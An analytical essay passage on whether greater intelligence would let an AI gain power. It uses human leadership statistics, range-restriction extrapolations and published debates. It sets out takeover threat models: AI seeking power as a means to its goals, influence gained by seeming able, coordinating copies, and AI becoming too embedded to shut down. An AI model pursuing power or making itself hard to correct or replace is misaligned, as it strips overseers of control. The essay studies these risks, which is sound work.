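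The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that people who fear a superintelligent AI switch between two meanings of "intelligence". If it means the ability to achieve your goals in many areas of life, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract concepts, then the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, and "the physicists are not running the world". Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump, he writes, is powerful because he heads a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, but he thinks that training models on tasks such as coding gives them a kind of intelligence only loosely related to power.

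*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 piece by the research group AI Impacts, makes the case at greater length. It notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than the people they represent.

The meta-analysis by Judge and colleagues is stronger evidence for this view than any list of famous leaders. It covers ordinary groups, and in a random pair the person with the higher test score is also higher on leadership only about 56% of the time. Famous leaders are a poor test because they are so rare. If a head of government is five standard deviations above average in leadership, and intelligence and leadership correlate .25, that person's expected IQ is only about 119. Even if the correlation were .60, the expected IQ would be 145, and about ten million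 people would have a higher one. So physicists would probably not be running the world even if intelligence mattered a great deal.

### What the leadership data can test

For a superhuman AI to take power from people, machines would have to become far more able than humans, and at least one would need aims that power would help it achieve. That machine would also have to turn its ability into influence that people could not take back. Leadership research can test only how ability turns into influence, and only in groups of people who judge one another, so the .19 correlation is no evidence about how able machines will become or what aims they will have.

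Research on groups bears slightly on LeCun's claim that the desire to dominate is unrelated to intelligence. In Prüfer's experiments, the more intelligent students tried to lead more often. But someone can suggest how to cross a river without wanting to dominate anyone, and students' motives may be weak evidence about a machine's.

A common answer to LeCun is that an AI could seek power without any drive to dominate, because money and influence help with almost any goal. AI Impacts agrees that they help but doubts that they are usually worth pursuing. Someone who wants a good romance could in theory benefit from ruling the universe, but trying to rule it would not be a sensible way to start. Whether an AI should seek power to achieve its goals depends on what they are and how easily it could gain power. If power were much easier for an AI to get, it would be worth pursuing for more goals.

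### Would a much larger gap in ability matter more?

The usual reply to the sceptics is that people differ from each other in intelligence far less than a machine might differ from them. One answer to the online question *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* compares the gap between a machine and a person to the gap between a person and a hamster. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress in AI, argues that it may be impossible to say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but that Mozart was clearly smarter than a tree shrew.

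This reply has an exact statistical form, because a correlation depends on how much people differ. Suppose each standard deviation of ability adds .25 of a standard deviation to leadership, and everything else that affects leadership stays the same. If the members of a group differed *u* times as widely in ability as people do, the correlation would be

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

This is the same formula that analysts use to correct for range restriction.

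| Spread of ability compared with the human population | Correlation between ability and leadership |
|---|---|
| The same | .25 |
| Twice as wide | .46 |
| Three times as wide | .61 |
| Ten times as wide | .93 |

In the last row, ability is the main factor in who leads, though each unit of it adds no more than before. A weak correlation between ability and leadership among people is therefore compatible with a strong one in a group that includes both people and far more able machines.

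Under the same assumption, an AI ten standard deviations more able than the average person would be 10 × .25 = 2.5 standard deviations above average in leadership. It would outrank a randomly chosen person about 96% of the time, so it would be a strong candidate to lead most meetings. But about one person in 160 is at least 2.5 standard deviations above average, so in a city of a million people, about 6,000 would still be ahead of it. To equal the top person in that city, it would need to be about 19 standard deviations above average in ability.

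A simple extrapolation predicts that a machine would have a good deal of influence, but less than many human leaders have. This prediction is unreliable because researchers measured the .25 correlation among people, nearly all of them within three standard deviations of the average, and the relationship may not be linear beyond that range. Influence could fall at higher levels of intelligence, as colleagues' ratings of managers may do above an IQ of about 120. It could also rise much more steeply if a machine could do things that no human can, such as finding a cure that a government badly needs.

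The phrase "ten standard deviations" has no clear meaning for an AI. IQ scores describe where someone ranks among other people, and if scores follow a bell curve, nobody among eight billion people would be expected to score that high. A model that answered all 50 questions on the Wonderlic test correctly would get the maximum score, which couldn't show how far its ability exceeded what the test measures.

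These objections apply equally to a sceptic who concludes from the weak correlation that a far more intelligent machine would gain little power. That conclusion also extends a pattern found among people to a machine outside the human range of intelligence.

AI Impacts disputes that people are nearly identical in ability. By its rough figures, the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while amateur play may be 400 to 2,800 points better than random moves. Under the standard rating formula, a 2,000-point gap means the weaker player would score about one point in every 100,000 games, so people can evidently differ enormously at a single task.

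This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the range of human intelligence as tiny. But much of the gap in chess comes from years of practice, so it isn't evidence that people differ as widely in general intelligence. Ability also affects the result unusually directly in chess, because a player can win without the agreement from other people that a leader needs.

Comparisons between species don't settle the question either. AI Impacts points out that elephants don't rule gnats, despite being far more intelligent. But elephants have little reason to try. People have power over chimpanzees, but AI Impacts attributes most human power to knowledge that many people have accumulated and shared. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean.

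On that account, a machine smarter than one person would still need access to society's knowledge, tools and cooperation to become powerful. This is less reassuring than it first appears, because AI Impacts guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating with one another.

### Which kind of intelligence?

Another reply is that the leadership data are sound but don't measure the relevant kind of intelligence. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares complain that films show clever characters as people who know many science facts and are bad at romance. They use "intelligence" to mean mental competence in the real world, including social skill, and judge it by whether someone's plans succeed. An AI that solved equations brilliantly but kept alienating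 the people it needed would not be superintelligent in this sense.

They illustrate this with Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who could give most opponents a rook and still win because his skill makes up for the missing piece. An AI that started with no money, allies or legal rights might likewise overcome that disadvantage if it were capable enough.

Under this definition, we can infer little about superintelligence from the correlation of .19 for test scores, because such tests leave out much of what helps people lead, such as reading a group's mood or knowing when to speak. But if intelligence includes whatever it takes to succeed, the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI could gain power is almost true by definition. The disagreement is then about whether developers will build a system with that range of abilities, which makes Patel's point about training on code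 important.

Human evidence gives Patel some support, because the abilities that help people lead don't always come together. A leader can be good at abstract puzzles but bad at recognizing emotions, and both abilities predicted success in the experiments by Weidmann and colleagues. But people have only one lifetime in which to learn, and one reader argued in reply to Patel that an AI trained on the right data could combine a great physicist's understanding of abstract ideas with a politician's feel for people. Patel himself allows that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has, though a model that excels at coding may lack them.

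Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that even very broad intelligence would not be enough to gain power. In a piece titled *2023*, Ball (2026) writes that "intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence". He doubts that a child with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would invent all of modern science, because most discoveries require experiments as well as thought. Some knowledge also exists only inside organisations. No single employee of the chipmaker TSMC knows everything the company needs to make its chips, and much of that knowledge has never been on the internet. An AI trying to take over the world would need capital and hidden information, have to predict complicated systems, and keep running into procedures that involve human oversight. Ball thinks this combination makes success very unlikely.

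Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence would not know everything. For example, they say even advanced aliens couldn't state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the sun. But they think people couldn't predict its mistakes, just as an ordinary investor can't predict which share prices are wrong. The disagreement is therefore about how much better than people an AI must be, and at which tasks, before human obstacles no longer stop it. An experiment in which students choose a leader for a survival exercise can't show this, since none of the candidates is far better than everyone else at overcoming obstacles.

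### When looking able is the skill

The leadership findings can also make the risk look larger. If people give influence to those who seem able, an AI could gain it by seeming able, even if its real ability grew more slowly than its apparent ability. People can change their manner only so much, and most never practise it in front of millions of judges, but developers can give a model that practice by training it on users' ratings.

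In its case against the importance of intelligence, AI Impacts observes that writers, actors and comedians can become very successful by displaying their cleverness, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions, less often become rich and famous. It takes this as a sign that intelligence is not very useful for strategy. But if people gain more by displaying intelligence than by using it, a machine that people find impressive has an advantage that its test scores don't measure.

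The earlier extrapolation gives a very different result if it uses perceived intelligence instead of measured intelligence. At a correlation of .60, a machine that seemed ten standard deviations more intelligent than the average person would be six standard deviations above average in leadership, a level reached by about one person in a billion. If shared raters inflated that correlation and the true figure is nearer .4, the machine would be four standard deviations above average, or about one in 30,000. These predictions deserve no more trust than the one for measured intelligence. But a sceptic who relies on the low correlation for measured intelligence has to explain why the higher correlation for perceived intelligence doesn't matter.

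It might not matter, partly because people approve of many things besides leadership. A chatbot may please its users by being patient and agreeable, and they may consult it without ever letting it decide anything. Few people want an assistant that takes charge as dominant people do. But being helpful can still bring influence, as it did for the prestigious members of the groups Cheng and colleagues studied.

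When chatbots changed people's opinions in experiments, those opinions mostly reverted within months, but a leader's authority lasts longer because other people also recognize it. A chatbot may persuade a million people separately without any of them thinking that the others should obey it.

### Gaining influence without being chosen

An AI can affect decisions without anyone accepting it as a leader. For example, a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan may change the patient's treatment because of the answer. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use began with individuals rather than with a formal decision by a hospital or law firm.

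The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast it spreads, and that the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and the military. The surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't show how often it changes a decision. Still, the surveys make it hard to argue that professionals will keep AI away from important work because they don't trust it.

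Competition could push companies to give an AI more control even if their managers don't like it, trust it or think it would make a good leader. Suppose five companies sell similar products, and one lets an AI set prices and choose suppliers. If that company's costs fall by 10%, the others may have to hand over the same decisions or lose customers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a possible result, in which people remain rich through investments or government payments while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Economic activity could then serve human needs less and less, and general prosperity could hide the change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says their proponents expect similar changes in culture and politics, for example through a flood of AI-written content or a state that AI runs efficiently but without democratic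 participation.

Patel doubts that a single brilliant AI would outthink the world, but he doesn't deny that large numbers of AIs could become powerful together. His essay is therefore less reassuring than its title suggests. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". He compares them with Britain during the Industrial Revolution, which became powerful because it had many inventors, although one of the greatest, Richard Trevithick, died poor.

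The reader who replied to him adds that these AIs could be thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goals. Human groups have to coordinate people with different abilities and interests, and whoever can direct the others gains power. Copies of one model might need much less coordination, though they might still disagree because each would have different information and instructions.

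Acting many times also makes a small advantage more valuable. In the online discussion of intelligence and power, the sceptic suggests that a much smarter AI might raise a decision's chance of success only from 45% to 48%, because nobody has enough information to do better. That difference hardly matters for one decision, but if the AI and a human rival each made 1,000 similar, independent decisions, the AI would have more successes about 91% of the time. A company that makes thousands of small decisions every day could gain a good deal from such an advantage.

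### Can people keep the authority?

Sceptics reasonably argue that doing more work doesn't automatically bring more power. AI Impacts points out that what people can do in society depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them. An AI that can't own property or hold office may do extremely valuable work while its owners collect the money. Employers may also choose a less capable system, or a person with ordinary software, because they can't be sure what a more capable AI would do.

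AI Impacts notes that companies pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and cause serious problems, but that people have mostly kept those problems manageable. This suggests that people can live with powerful organisations whose aims differ from their own. The comparison is incomplete, because companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or report wrongdoing. If AI systems replaced most of the staff, that check would weaken.

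Legal authority may also matter less than it seems. LeCun pictures a clever adviser working for a leader who still makes the decisions. That works if the leader can judge the advice, or can at least ask another adviser. A minister who receives 200 AI-written recommendations a day and has time to examine five has only formal control over the other 195. The minister may reasonably trust the AI because its previous advice turned out well, but the AI would still be shaping most of the decisions.

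People can discount a machine's advice once they know its aims, as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. But that chatbot had an aim that researchers could state on a label. In the gradual scenario, no AI needs to want power. Each system could do its assigned work while people lost the skills and institutions they would need to manage without it. LeCun's argument about motive is therefore much stronger against a deliberate takeover than against this slower loss of control.

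*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals or take the work back. Delegation becomes dangerous if they lose that power permanently. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) warns that a superintelligence might become so deeply involved in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption.

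The four students on the video call could replace Ben with Ana next week and lose only a little time. A hospital that had used an AI to schedule its operations for ten years, and no longer employed anyone who knew how to do it, would find the AI much harder to replace. This could happen even if the staff had never thought the AI especially intelligent.
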